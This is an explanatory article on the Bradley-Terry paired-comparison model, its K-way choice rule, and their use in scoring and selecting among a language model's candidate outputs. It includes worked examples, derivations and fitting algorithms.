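# The Bradley-Terry preference model and its K-way extension for selecting among candidate outputs

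## Choosing among candidate outputs by comparison

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a numerical score, and the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The items can be chess players, wines, academic journals or, as here, answers from a language model. The K-way extension uses the same scores to calculate the probability that a person picks each item from a set of K.

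A language model usually gives different answers to the same prompt because it chooses its words partly at random. Developers can therefore sample several answers, called candidate outputs, and return the best one. For some prompts, a program can find a good candidate by running the code or checking the arithmetic. A letter of condolence or a summary of a long report can't be checked this way, so a rater, either a person or a second language model, has to judge the candidates.

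### Why raters compare instead of grading

Grading is the obvious way to have raters judge outputs, and in principle a grade is more informative than a comparison. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a person judging how relevant an image is to a search query. A grade can take about a hundred values, while a choice between two images yields a single bit. Sorting the grades also recovers every comparison, so it seems that comparisons could never do better.

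That argument assumes that sorted grades contain no more mistakes than direct comparisons do. Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For each task, they randomly split 100 workers between two versions of the same questions. Workers in the grading version typed a number, such as the age of a person in a photograph. Workers in the comparison version saw the questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. The researchers then turned the grades into comparisons by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions, and counted the errors in both sets. The two tasks on taglines and search results had no correct answers, so for those they counted how often workers contradicted one another. The figures below come from the later and fuller paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), which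 revised several earlier figures.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, grading | Median time, comparing | Median time, grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
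| Quality of product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than grading in six of the seven tasks, and grading took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long. In the seventh task, workers judged taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, and comparing saved time but did not improve agreement. This task is the closest in the table to judging a chatbot's answer, so the results for circles and piano notes are not enough on their own to support using comparisons for text.

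A lower error rate per answer doesn't guarantee a better ranking, because each comparison carries less information than a grade. For three of the tasks, the 2015 paper therefore also fitted scores to the answers of five workers at a time and compared the resulting order with the true one using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.55 for comparisons and 0.09 for grades on city distances, 0.51 and 0.30 on piano notes, and 0.28 and 0.13 on spelling. When the researchers measured the error in the scores themselves, grading did very slightly better on spelling, where it had been nearly as accurate per answer as comparison. In their theoretical analysis, the error of both methods changes at the same rate as items or answers are added, so the choice between them depends on how noisy the individual answers are and how widely the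 true scores are spread.

*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a paper on evaluating dialogue systems, gives one explanation for why comparisons should be less noisy than ratings. A grader has to apply the same standard to every item, whereas a comparison involves only the items being compared and needs no such consistency. Shah and colleagues add that some graders are generous and others harsh, and that a grader's habits can shift over time. In a comparison, the same rater judges both answers at the same time, so a general tendency to give high or low marks doesn't affect the result.

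Judge models show a similar pattern on text. In *QuRating* (2024), GPT-3.5-turbo judged the writing style of documents, once by grading each from 1 to 10 and once by comparing every pair. On 45 pairs, the comparisons agreed with human judgments at a Kendall's tau of 0.79, versus 0.61 for the grades. The test was small, and newer models have long since replaced GPT-3.5-turbo. *MENLO* (2025), a study of the native-like quality of responses in 47 languages, found a similar advantage. Its judge models graded responses on a five-point rubric, either one at a time or two together, and the grades were substantially more reliable when the judges saw two. Since the judges gave grades in both cases, the benefit must have come from seeing a second response.

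Developers often collect both grades and comparisons. For *Command A* (2025), an enterprise language model, annotators first graded each of two answers from 1 to 5, then stated a preference on a five-step scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, with a tie in the middle. The developers pooled strong and weak preferences when computing win rates. They found that the finer scale did not change the ranking of the models, although it helped annotators feel confident in their choices. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that common practice is to train on relative judgments and keep grades as supplementary information. In early work at Anthropic, researchers recorded preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to wins and losses for training.

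Reducing judgments to comparisons discards information about how good each answer is. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer need not be correct; it only has to be better than the alternatives shown. A rater who chooses A over B may think both are poor. Any system that selects on comparisons will therefore return the best of a bad batch without indicating that the batch was bad.

### From comparisons to one output

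Three candidates form only three pairs, but sixteen form 120, which is too many to judge while a user waits for an answer. Some pairs may therefore never be compared. Raters also disagree, so A may beat B seven times and lose three. To choose a single output from such records, a system needs a score for each candidate and a rule for selecting by score.

As a running example, suppose a user asks a language model why the sky is blue, and the model produces three candidate outputs, A, B and C. Raters repeatedly compare them two at a time. Suppose A beats B in about 73 of every 100 comparisons, B beats C equally often, and A beats C in about 88 of every 100. The Bradley-Terry model then gives them scores spaced one unit apart, which we can write as 2, 1 and 0.

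The K-way choice rule uses the scores to predict that a rater who sees all three answers together will pick A about 67 percent of the time, B about 24 percent and C about 9 percent. This prediction is untested, since no rater in the example has yet seen all three at once. A system can use these shares as selection weights, the probabilities of returning each candidate, and draw one at random. It can also simply return A, the candidate with the highest score, which is called best-of-n. For a prompt like this one, the two methods give the user different answers about one time in three.

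The example leaves out the fact that candidates for a new prompt are themselves new, so no rater has compared them. Developers therefore use a reward model, a network that learns from past comparisons to score any response to any prompt. The remaining steps are the same, but the scores are now predictions of what raters would have preferred.

### Two uses of the scores

Such scores can be used to select a response at answer time. The system samples n candidates, the reward model scores them, and the user receives one. The language model doesn't change, but the system uses extra computation to generate and score candidates that nobody reads. Lambert reports that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use more computation per query, often rely on related techniques.

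The other use is training language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons of its responses and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

The same reward model can be used for both selection and training, but its mistakes have different consequences. A selection rule can do no worse than return the worst of the n candidates, all of which the unmodified language model produced. Training has no such limit because it changes what the model produces, so an error in the scores can affect answers even to prompts that were not used in training. Rejection sampling combines the two. Developers select high-scoring outputs, often from 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt,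 and then train the language model to imitate them. The focus here is selection, and training is relevant where it supplies the reward models or evidence about how they fail.

### History and names

The statistics are much older than their use in choosing among candidate outputs. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment, a method for placing items on a scale by having people compare them in pairs. He applied it to sensations such as the heaviness of objects, and soon afterwards to attitudes, which have no physical measurement. In his model, each item produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and a person picks the item that makes the stronger impression. The standard version assumes that this variation is normally distributed.

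The mathematician Ernst Zermelo described what is now called the Bradley-Terry model in 1928, as a way to rate chess players in a tournament from their wins and losses. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) describe the years between as quiet for the whole subject, which became active again in the 1950s and 1960s. They also note that Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model usually give very similar results when fitted to data. Thurstone's model uses a normal curve to convert a score gap into a probability, while the Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve.

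R. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom covers picking one item from a set of any size. When the set has two members, the axiom gives the Bradley-Terry formula, so the model is sometimes called the Bradley-Terry-Luce, or BTL, model. In 1975 Robin Plackett published an analysis of complete rankings. The Plackett-Luce model, named after both men, treats a ranking as a series of picks, the first from the whole set and each later one from the items that remain. The Elo ratings used in chess are closely related to the Bradley-Terry model.

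Lambert traces the modern use in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues in which people compared short clips of programs learning to play Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* extended the approach to text in 2019 and established much of the vocabulary, including the term "reward model". Researchers next applied it to summarisation and, in OpenAI's InstructGPT, to following instructions. When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, it said it had trained the system with the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. Reward models based on the Bradley-Terry formula are still the most common kind, although developers now combine RLHF with other techniques, such as training on problems whose answers a program can check.

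### Notation

Papers on these models use the same letters for different things. The number of outputs a rater compares is especially easy to confuse with the number a system samples, so the two have separate symbols here.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| r_i | Score of candidate i | 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C |
| exp(r_i) | Strength of candidate i, always positive | About 7.39, 2.72 and 1 |
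| r_i - r_j | Log-odds that i beats j: the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing | 1 for A against B |
| K | Number of outputs that a rater compares at once | 2 for pairs, 3 for a pick among all of them |
| n | Number of outputs that the system samples for selection | 3 |
| t | Temperature, in selection weights proportional to exp(r/t) | 1 for the shares of 67, 24 and 9 percent |

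K and n need not match. A reward model can learn from pairs alone (K = 2) and then be used to choose among 16 candidates (n = 16). The reference model is the language model that generates the candidates. A temperature t near zero gives nearly all the weight to the top-scoring candidate, while a very large t makes the choice almost uniform.

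## The pairwise rule and what it assumes

In the Bradley-Terry model, every candidate has a strength, which is a positive number. The probability that candidate i beats candidate j is i's share of their combined strength. With s for strength, the rule is:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

The score is the logarithm of the strength, so s_i = exp(r_i). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by s_i gives the same rule in terms of scores:

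P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_i - r_j)))

In the example, A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and strengths of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. A therefore beats B with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. B beats C with probability 2.72 / 3.72, which is also 73 percent because the score gap is again one point. A beats C with probability 7.39 / 8.39, or 88 percent.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The odds that i beats j are s_i / s_j, or exp(r_i - r_j), so each extra point of score multiplies the odds by 2.72.

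| Score gap | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20.1 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

The first point of score difference adds 23 percentage points to the win rate, while the third adds only 7. Win rates close to 100 percent are therefore a poor guide to the size of the difference, because a few more or fewer losses can change the estimate by a whole point.

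### Multiplying odds along a chain

One way to derive the formula starts from an assumption about odds, which the statistician I. J. Good used in *On the Marking of Chess-Players* (1955). The paper proposes a way to rate players. Good wrote it after reading in the British Chess Federation's yearbook about a grading system that always let a player benefit from facing an opponent rated more than 500 points higher.

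Good assumed that odds multiply along a chain:

odds(i over k) = odds(i over j) × odds(j over k)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the odds are 2.72 to 1 for both A over B and B over C, they must be 7.39 to 1 for A over C, a win rate of 88 percent.

1. Choose any item as a reference, say C, and define each item's score as the logarithm of its odds against C. C has even odds against itself, so its score is 0.
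2. To compare any i and j, go through C. The odds of i over C are exp(r_i), and the odds of C over j are 1 / exp(r_j). Their product is exp(r_i - r_j).
3. Convert the odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus themselves. The result is exp(r_i - r_j) / (1 + exp(r_i - r_j)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Hamilton and colleagues describe Thomas Jech's 1983 argument for the assumption. Suppose raters compare A with B once and B with C once, but never A with C. If A beats B and B beats C, we count A as better than C. If both results go the other way, we count C as better. Otherwise, we draw no conclusion. In the example, we count A as better 53 percent of the time and C as better 7 percent of the time. When we do draw a conclusion, it favors A 88 percent of the time, which matches the prediction from multiplying the odds. Jech called this the only correct way to compare teams in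 an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues consider a little bold. Thurstone's model supports their caution, because it also predicts the result of A against C from the other two pairs but gives a slightly different number.

The assumption that odds multiply can be tested on data. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reproduces the answers of 303 students in Vienna who compared six European universities, two at a time, as places to spend a semester abroad. Leaving out students with no preference, 186 chose London over Paris and 91 chose Paris, while 203 chose Paris over Stockholm and 70 chose Stockholm. Multiplying these odds predicts that 86 percent would choose London over Stockholm, and 88 percent did. Multiplying the odds of London over Milan by those of Milan over Barcelona predicts that 76 percent would choose London over Barcelona, which matches the students'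 answers. The same calculation for Paris over St. Gallen, again through Milan, predicts 66 percent, but only 58 percent chose Paris. That difference could be due to chance, since only 180 students expressed a preference between Paris and Milan.

### Comparing noisy impressions

The formula also follows from Thurstone's idea that a rater forms an impression of each item and picks the item with the stronger impression. Suppose the impression of candidate i is its score r_i plus random noise, and the noise is independent across candidates and follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that the impression of i is no higher than x is then exp(-exp(-(x - r_i))), which equals exp(-s_i exp(-x)) because s_i = exp(r_i).

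1. Suppose the impression of i has the value x. Then i wins if the impression of j is lower than x, which has probability exp(-s_j exp(-x)).
2. The probability density of the impression of i at x is the derivative of its formula above, s_i exp(-x) exp(-s_i exp(-x)).
3. Multiplying the two gives s_i exp(-x) exp(-(s_i + s_j) exp(-x)).
4. Adding this up over every possible x gives the total chance that i wins. Substituting u for exp(-x) turns the sum into the integral of s_i exp(-(s_i + s_j)u) from zero to infinity, which equals s_i / (s_i + s_j).

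In 1967, Thompson and Singh gave a reason for using the Gumbel distribution (summarised by Hamilton and colleagues). They supposed that a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, its noise is approximately normal, as Thurstone assumed. If it is the strongest of them, the noise follows a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimuli. The average would describe a rater who weighs everything in an answer, and the strongest stimulus would describe one who reacts to its most striking feature.

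A good fit to data does not show that raters work in the second way, because other kinds of noise give the same formula. For example, the impressions could follow exponential distributions whose means equal the strengths.

### How Thurstone's model differs

Normal noise gives Thurstone's model. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), a paper from an acoustics conference, states it in a general form that allows each item its own spread of noise, σ:

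P(i beats j) = Φ((r_i - r_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The commonly used version gives every item the same σ, so the probability again depends only on the difference in scores.

The running example shows why the two models usually fit alike. If we fit Thurstone's model to the 73 percent win rates for A over B and B over C, each gap equals 0.616 standard deviations of the noise in the difference. The gap between A and C is then 1.232, so A should beat C 89.1 percent of the time, compared with 88.1 percent under the Bradley-Terry model. Even if we knew the other two win rates exactly, we would need about 4,000 comparisons of A with C for this difference to be twice its standard error.

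The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models differ more when candidates are far apart in strength. If six candidates are ranked so that each beats the next 73 percent of the time, the weakest beats the strongest about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and once in 1,000 under Thurstone. Data sets rarely contain many comparisons between such unequal candidates, and choosing the best candidate seldom requires knowing exactly how often the worst would win.

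Stern's *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (1990) connects the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models through a scoring contest. Two competitors score points at random, each at their own rate, and the first to reach a set number of points wins. The win probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model when that number is one and approach Thurstone's as it grows without limit. The choice between the models is therefore mostly practical. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) includes easier computation among its reasons for using Bradley-Terry.

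### Assumptions and signs of failure

The most basic assumption is that one number is enough to describe each candidate. This implies that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Statisticians call this property strong stochastic transitivity, and Cattelan notes that both the Bradley-Terry model and the standard Thurstone model have it. In the example, A must beat C at least 73 percent of the time. A rate of 60 percent would break the rule even though A still wins most comparisons. A cycle, in which C usually beats A, would break it more severely. The rule can fail systematically when raters judge different pairs on different qualities, such as one pair of answers on accuracy and another on length. A single score also fails when groups of raters want different things. Among the Viennese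 students, for example, those who knew Italian well were much more likely to choose Milan.

The rule also assumes that the noise in the difference has the same spread for every pair. Suppose the language model produces a fourth answer that explains the blue sky with a joke. Raters like it as much as B on average, but their reactions vary so much that the noise in every comparison involving the joke is twice as wide. Under Thurstone's model, A then beats the joke in 62 percent of comparisons and B in 73 percent, and the joke beats C in 62 percent. Multiplying the odds that A beats the joke by the odds that the joke beats C predicts that A beats C in 73 percent of comparisons, but the rate under Thurstone's model is 89 percent. When an item's noise is unusually wide, its results against both strong and weak opponents are closer to even than any single score can explain.

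The items can have different amounts of noise without causing this problem, as long as the differences between items have equal spread. Cattelan gives an example of three items whose noise has variances of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, with correlations between some of the items. Even with unlimited paired comparisons, we could not distinguish this noise from independent noise of variance 1, because in both cases the difference between any two items has a variance of 2.

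Standard methods for fitting the model also treat comparisons as independent. This is reasonable if each comparison comes from a different person, but someone who judges many pairs brings the same tastes to each. Wins that cluster by rater are a sign of this problem. For 100 independent comparisons of A with B, the standard error of a 73 percent win rate is about 4 percentage points. If ten people each gave the same answer ten times, there would be only ten independent observations, and the standard error would be about 14 points. The estimated scores might look reasonable even though their reported standard errors are far too small.

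Another assumption is that the order of presentation has no effect. To detect an order effect, researchers can show each pair both ways round and check whether A wins equally often in first and second place. Sports statisticians face the same problem with home advantage and handle it by adding a term to the log-odds:

log-odds(i over j) = r_i - r_j + h

where i is the item in the favoured position. If h is 0.5 in favour of the first answer, A beats B 82 percent of the time when A comes first and 62 percent when it comes second. Two equally good answers would split 62 to 38 in favour of whichever came first. Showing each order equally often removes the advantage for either candidate, although it still moves the average win rate for A slightly towards 50 percent.

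Context can cause a similar problem. A rater who has just read an excellent answer may judge the next pair more harshly, and may be harsher on one candidate than the other. The win rate for the same two candidates would then depend on what the rater saw before them. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent this effect, since its only inputs are the two candidates' scores.

### Allowing for ties

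The basic rule requires a winner in every comparison, but raters often have no preference. In the university survey, the proportion of students who expressed no preference ranged from 6 percent for London against Stockholm to 22 percent for Milan against Barcelona. Forcing these students to choose would have produced guesses, and dropping their answers would have lost the information that they found the two universities about equally attractive.

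In 1970 Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties. His version gives the three possible outcomes of a comparison these relative weights:

i wins : j wins : tie = s_i : s_j : δ√(s_i s_j)

Each outcome's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. The number δ controls how common ties are. Two equally strong candidates tie with probability δ / (2 + δ), and ties become less likely as the strengths move apart. With δ at 0.5, equally strong candidates tie 20 percent of the time. At the same δ, A beats B 60 percent of the time, B wins 22 percent, and they tie 18 percent. A and C, which are further apart in strength, tie only 14 percent of the time.

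*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) explains that the extension keeps the original rule for comparisons that have a winner. In 100 comparisons, A and B tie 18 times and A wins 60 of the other 82, which is again 73 percent. Each tie counts as half a win for each side when the scores are fitted. If every item meets every other the same number of times, the ranking matches that of a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of δ.

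Rao and Kupper had proposed a different extension in 1967. In their model, raters report a tie when the difference between their two impressions is below a threshold. Cattelan fitted the version of this model with normal noise to the university data. It gave London a 61 percent chance of being preferred, Paris a 28 percent chance, and no preference an 11 percent chance. Splitting the undecided answers equally between the universities had given London 66 percent. Both methods produced the same ranking and very similar scores, though Cattelan warns that results can differ when ties are common. With more thresholds, the model can use graded answers such as strong and mild preference.

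Neither extension fully explains why people decline to choose, because both make the chance of a tie depend only on the score gap. Cattelan's scores for St. Gallen and Barcelona are almost identical, yet only 8 percent of students had no preference between them, compared with 22 percent for Milan and Barcelona, whose scores are further apart. Something besides the score gap must have affected whether the students felt able to decide.

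### What the rule assumes about annotators

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that influential early papers on RLHF used the Bradley-Terry formula without explaining what it implied about annotators, the people who compare language-model outputs. Their paper gives three assumptions that are sufficient to derive the formula.

1. Every response to a given prompt has a true score, which does not vary.
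2. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the true score of each response, and always picks the response with the higher total.
3. Across annotators, the difference between the biases for two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, whatever the prompt and responses.

Under these assumptions, all the randomness comes from which annotator sees a pair. The 73 percent win rate for A means that 73 in 100 annotators prefer A, and each would make the same choice again. The formula also fits annotators who waver. If every annotator picked A with probability 0.73 each time, two answers from the same person would agree only 61 percent of the time. Win rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, but showing annotators the same pair twice can. The distinction affects what a system could gain from more data, because asking one annotator repeatedly would average out wavering but would not reveal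 what other annotators prefer.

If the biases for individual responses are independent Gumbel variables with the same spread, the bias differences between A and B, B and C, and A and C all follow the logistic distribution that the third assumption requires. This is the noise model from the derivation above, with variation between people replacing variation in one person's impressions. The difference between A and C is the sum of the other two, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. But Sun and colleagues point out that these two differences are not independent, because both contain the bias for B.

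The assumption that the biases have the same spread for every prompt is less plausible. Annotators probably agree more about which proof is clearer than about which poem is more moving. If so, a small difference in clarity could produce the same win rate as a large difference in poetic quality, and the model would give both pairs the same score gap. This makes score gaps from different prompts difficult to compare, though it need not change the order of candidates for one prompt if the spread is similar within that prompt.

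Judge models fit the three assumptions less naturally. A single judge provides no variation between annotators, so if it always returns the same verdict on a pair, A wins either every comparison or none. No finite score gap produces a win rate of 100 or 0 percent. A judge that samples its verdicts at random can produce intermediate rates, but these measure that judge's variability, which may differ from how much people disagree.

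### What the scores mean

Only differences between scores affect the predictions. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 for A, B and C give the same win rates as 2, 1 and 0, so the position of zero is a convention. Researchers usually fix it by giving one item a score of 0, as the example does with C, or by making the scores add up to 0, which would give 1, 0 and -1. In the strength form, multiplying every strength by the same positive number also leaves the win rates unchanged.

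Scores from separate sets of comparisons may therefore have different zeros. In Cattelan's example of two beverage studies, researchers can place the drinks from both on one scale only if at least one drink appears in both. The same limit applies to candidates for different prompts. If no rater has compared answers to the sky question with answers to a question about tides, a score of 2 for a sky answer and 1 for a tides answer does not show which is better.

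The noise sets the unit of the scale. If the Gumbel noise had a spread of b instead of the standard 1, the probability that i beats j would depend on (r_i - r_j) / b. We can estimate this ratio from comparisons, but not the gap and b separately, so the model fixes the spread at 1. The noise in the difference between two impressions then has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the one-point gap between A and B is little more than half of the typical variation in raters' comparisons.

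As a result, changing the raters can change the scores even if the candidates stay the same. Suppose a less attentive group judges A, B and C with twice as much noise. The fitted scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the win rate for A over B falls from 73 to 62 percent, although the answers differ as much as before. The order remains correct, and best-of-n selection depends only on the order. But a rule that turns score gaps into selection weights will spread its choices more evenly when the less attentive group supplies the comparisons. Trained networks can also stretch the scale for reasons unrelated to the raters.

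Comparisons don't measure absolute quality, so the scores don't either. Three wrong answers about the sky could also score 2, 1 and 0, so a system can't reliably use a fixed threshold, such as 1.5, to decide whether an answer is good enough to show.

To set such a threshold, developers need information beyond the comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a distribution of quality ratings for each response, and labels some of the training data as good, normal or bad to tie the ratings to an absolute scale. The labels made little difference to how well the model identified preferred responses. Across four model sizes, the average result on four benchmarks changed by between -0.3 and +0.7 points. This is consistent with the mathematics, since identifying the better response requires only the difference between two scores.

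## Scoring a fixed set of candidates from their comparisons

The Bradley-Terry formula turns scores into win rates. A developer with a record of comparisons has to do the reverse and find the scores that best explain the results. Suppose raters compare each pair in the running example ten times. A beats B seven times, B beats C seven times, and A beats C eight times.

No set of scores reproduces all three records exactly, so the scores have to be a compromise. If the odds are 7 to 3 for both A over B and B over C, A should beat C 84 percent of the time, but it won only 80 percent.

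### Maximum likelihood

The usual compromise is the set of scores that makes the observed results most probable. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole record, called the likelihood, is a product:

p_AB^7 (1 - p_AB)^3 × p_BC^7 (1 - p_BC)^3 × p_AC^8 (1 - p_AC)^2

Here p_AB is the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B. We maximise the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. If we raise A's score slightly, each win over B adds to this sum at the rate 1 - p_AB, and each loss to B subtracts from it at the rate p_AB. Seven wins and three losses therefore contribute 7(1 - p_AB) - 3p_AB, or 7 - 10p_AB, which is A's actual wins over B minus the number expected under the model.

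At the maximum, these differences must add up to zero for every candidate. With m_ij for the number of times raters compared i with j, the condition is:

observed wins of i = sum over j of m_ij × p_ij

A has 15 wins, B has 10 and C has 5. Scores of about 0.76, 0 and -0.76 meet the condition.

| Pair | Observed wins | Fitted chance | Expected wins in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7 | 68% | 6.8 |
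| B over C | 7 | 68% | 6.8 |
| A over C | 8 | 82% | 8.2 |

A's expected wins are 6.8 + 8.2 = 15, as observed, although neither pair matches its own record exactly.

The thirty results are about 35 times as probable under the fitted scores as under equal scores, but only 1.3 times as probable as under the scores of 2, 1 and 0 used earlier. Thirty comparisons are therefore good evidence that the candidates differ, but they don't determine the size of the differences precisely.

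The fit uses only each candidate's total wins and the number of times each pair met. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1963 result by Bühlmann and Huber that derives the Bradley-Terry model from this property. Very different records can therefore produce the same scores. Suppose A beats B in all ten of their comparisons, B beats C in all ten of theirs, and A and C win five each against each other. The totals are again 15, 10 and 5, so the scores are again 0.76, 0 and -0.76, even though the fitted win rates now match the results poorly. A developer can detect this by comparing the fitted and observed win rates for each pair.

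When every pair of candidates is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank them in the same order as their win totals. The two rankings can differ only when some candidates have faced more comparisons or stronger opponents than others.

### Finding the scores step by step

The condition on expected wins rarely has a closed-form solution, so programs solve it iteratively. Zermelo published the classic procedure along with the model. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explained why it works and extended it to models with ties, home advantage and full rankings. The log-likelihood is the sum of W_i ln(s_i) over candidates minus the sum of m_ij ln(s_i + s_j) over pairs, where s_i is the strength of candidate i, W_i is its total wins, and m_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j.

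1. The terms ln(s_i + s_j) make the problem difficult because they tie the strengths together. Replace each one with its tangent at the current strengths.
2. A logarithm never rises above its tangent. The simplified function therefore equals the true one at the current strengths and is never above it elsewhere, so any change that raises the simplified function also raises the likelihood.
3. The simplified function treats each strength separately. Its maximum gives the update s_i = W_i / (sum over j of m_ij / (s_i + s_j)), with the current strengths on the right-hand side.
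4. Repeat until the strengths stop changing.

In the example, every strength starts at 1, and we update A, B and C in turn. A becomes 15 / (10/2 + 10/2) = 1.5. B becomes 10 / (10/2.5 + 10/2) = 1.11, using the new value for A, and C becomes 0.57. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the table below sets B's score to 0 after each round.

The last two columns show a faster update from *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022). The new s_i is the sum over j of w_ij s_j / (s_i + s_j), divided by the sum over j of w_ji / (s_i + s_j), where w_ij is the number of times i beat j.

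| Round | A, Zermelo | C, Zermelo | A, Newman | C, Newman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | -0.66 | 0.53 | -0.85 |
| 2 | 0.49 | -0.80 | 0.78 | -0.75 |
| 3 | 0.61 | -0.80 | 0.75 | -0.76 |
| Final | 0.76 | -0.76 | 0.76 | -0.76 |

Both procedures reach the same scores. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Newman's took 12 rounds on average and Zermelo's took 1,270. On 247,531 real judgments about which of two photographed people looked older, Newman's took 22 rounds and Zermelo's took 911. The difference in speed matters little for a few candidate answers, because a judge model takes far longer to compare two texts than a computer takes to fit the scores.

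Newman's update is sure to reach the right scores only if the program changes one strength at a time. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, showed that it can fail to converge when all strengths change together, even with only two candidates. If A beat B seven times out of ten, the correct ratio of their strengths is 2.33. Starting from equal strengths and updating both at once makes the ratio alternate forever between 5.44 and 1. Updating A first and then B gives 2.33 in a single round. Han and colleagues conclude that the method's speed comes more from updating in turn than from the formula.

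### When there are no finite scores

If A wins all twenty of its comparisons, the condition requires A's expected wins to equal twenty. No finite score achieves this. Raising A's score always makes the results more probable, so the best score is infinite. Newman's update reaches infinity in one step because it divides by A's losses, which are zero. Zermelo's update approaches infinity gradually, so a program that stops after a fixed number of rounds will report a score that looks ordinary but depends on when it stopped.

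Groups can cause the same failure. If raters compare A only with B and C only with D, the two pairs have no common scale, as with the beverage studies. Adding one comparison between the pairs does not help, because the loser's pair still has no win over the other. Hunter points out that doubling every strength in an unbeaten group raises the likelihood. The scores are finite only if each group has at least one win over the other, however we divide the candidates into two groups. L. R. Ford stated this condition in 1957. To meet it, Newman had to remove 3 of 66 monkeys from a data set on dominance in a wild troop.

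Verdicts from judge models often violate the condition because they are consistent. If a judge compares every pair once and its verdicts form a perfect order, each candidate beats all those ranked below it, and the fitted gap between every two neighbours is infinite. The best candidate is clear, but the fit provides no usable scores.

A common fix is to add a prior, an assumption about the scores made before seeing any results. Newman assumes that an item's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. This is equivalent to giving every item one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary opponent with a score of 0. It makes all scores finite and slightly shrinks the differences between them. In the thirty-comparison example, the strengths become exactly 2, 1 and 0.5, which gives scores of 0.69, 0 and -0.69.

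The prior has more influence on the gaps between scores when there are fewer comparisons. Suppose A beats B and C, and B beats C. The scores of A, B and C are 0.91, 0 and -0.91 with one verdict per pair, and 2.48, 0 and -2.48 if the judge repeats each verdict ten times. Best-of-n returns A in both cases, but the K-way rule would give A a share of 64 percent with one verdict per pair and 92 percent with ten.

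A prior also produces scores for groups of candidates that were never compared with each other, but it adds no evidence about which group is better. Suppose A beats B seven times out of ten, C beats D nine times out of ten, and neither A nor B is ever compared with C or D. With Newman's prior, C scores 0.90 and A scores 0.38. A system that returned C would be assuming that the two pairs are equally good on average.

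### How many comparisons to collect

In the thirty-comparison example, the gap between A and B is 0.76 with a standard error of about 0.57, so B could easily be the better answer. For the gap to be twice its standard error, raters would need to compare each pair about 23 times, for a total of about 70 comparisons. Candidates half as far apart need four times as many comparisons, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

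More candidates also require more verdicts. Eight candidates can be ranked in 40,320 orders, and one verdict can at best halve the number still possible, so sorting them takes at least 16 verdicts even if the judge never errs. Sorting 16 candidates takes at least 45, out of 120 possible pairs. This minimum grows like n log n, much more slowly than the number of pairs, which grows like n².

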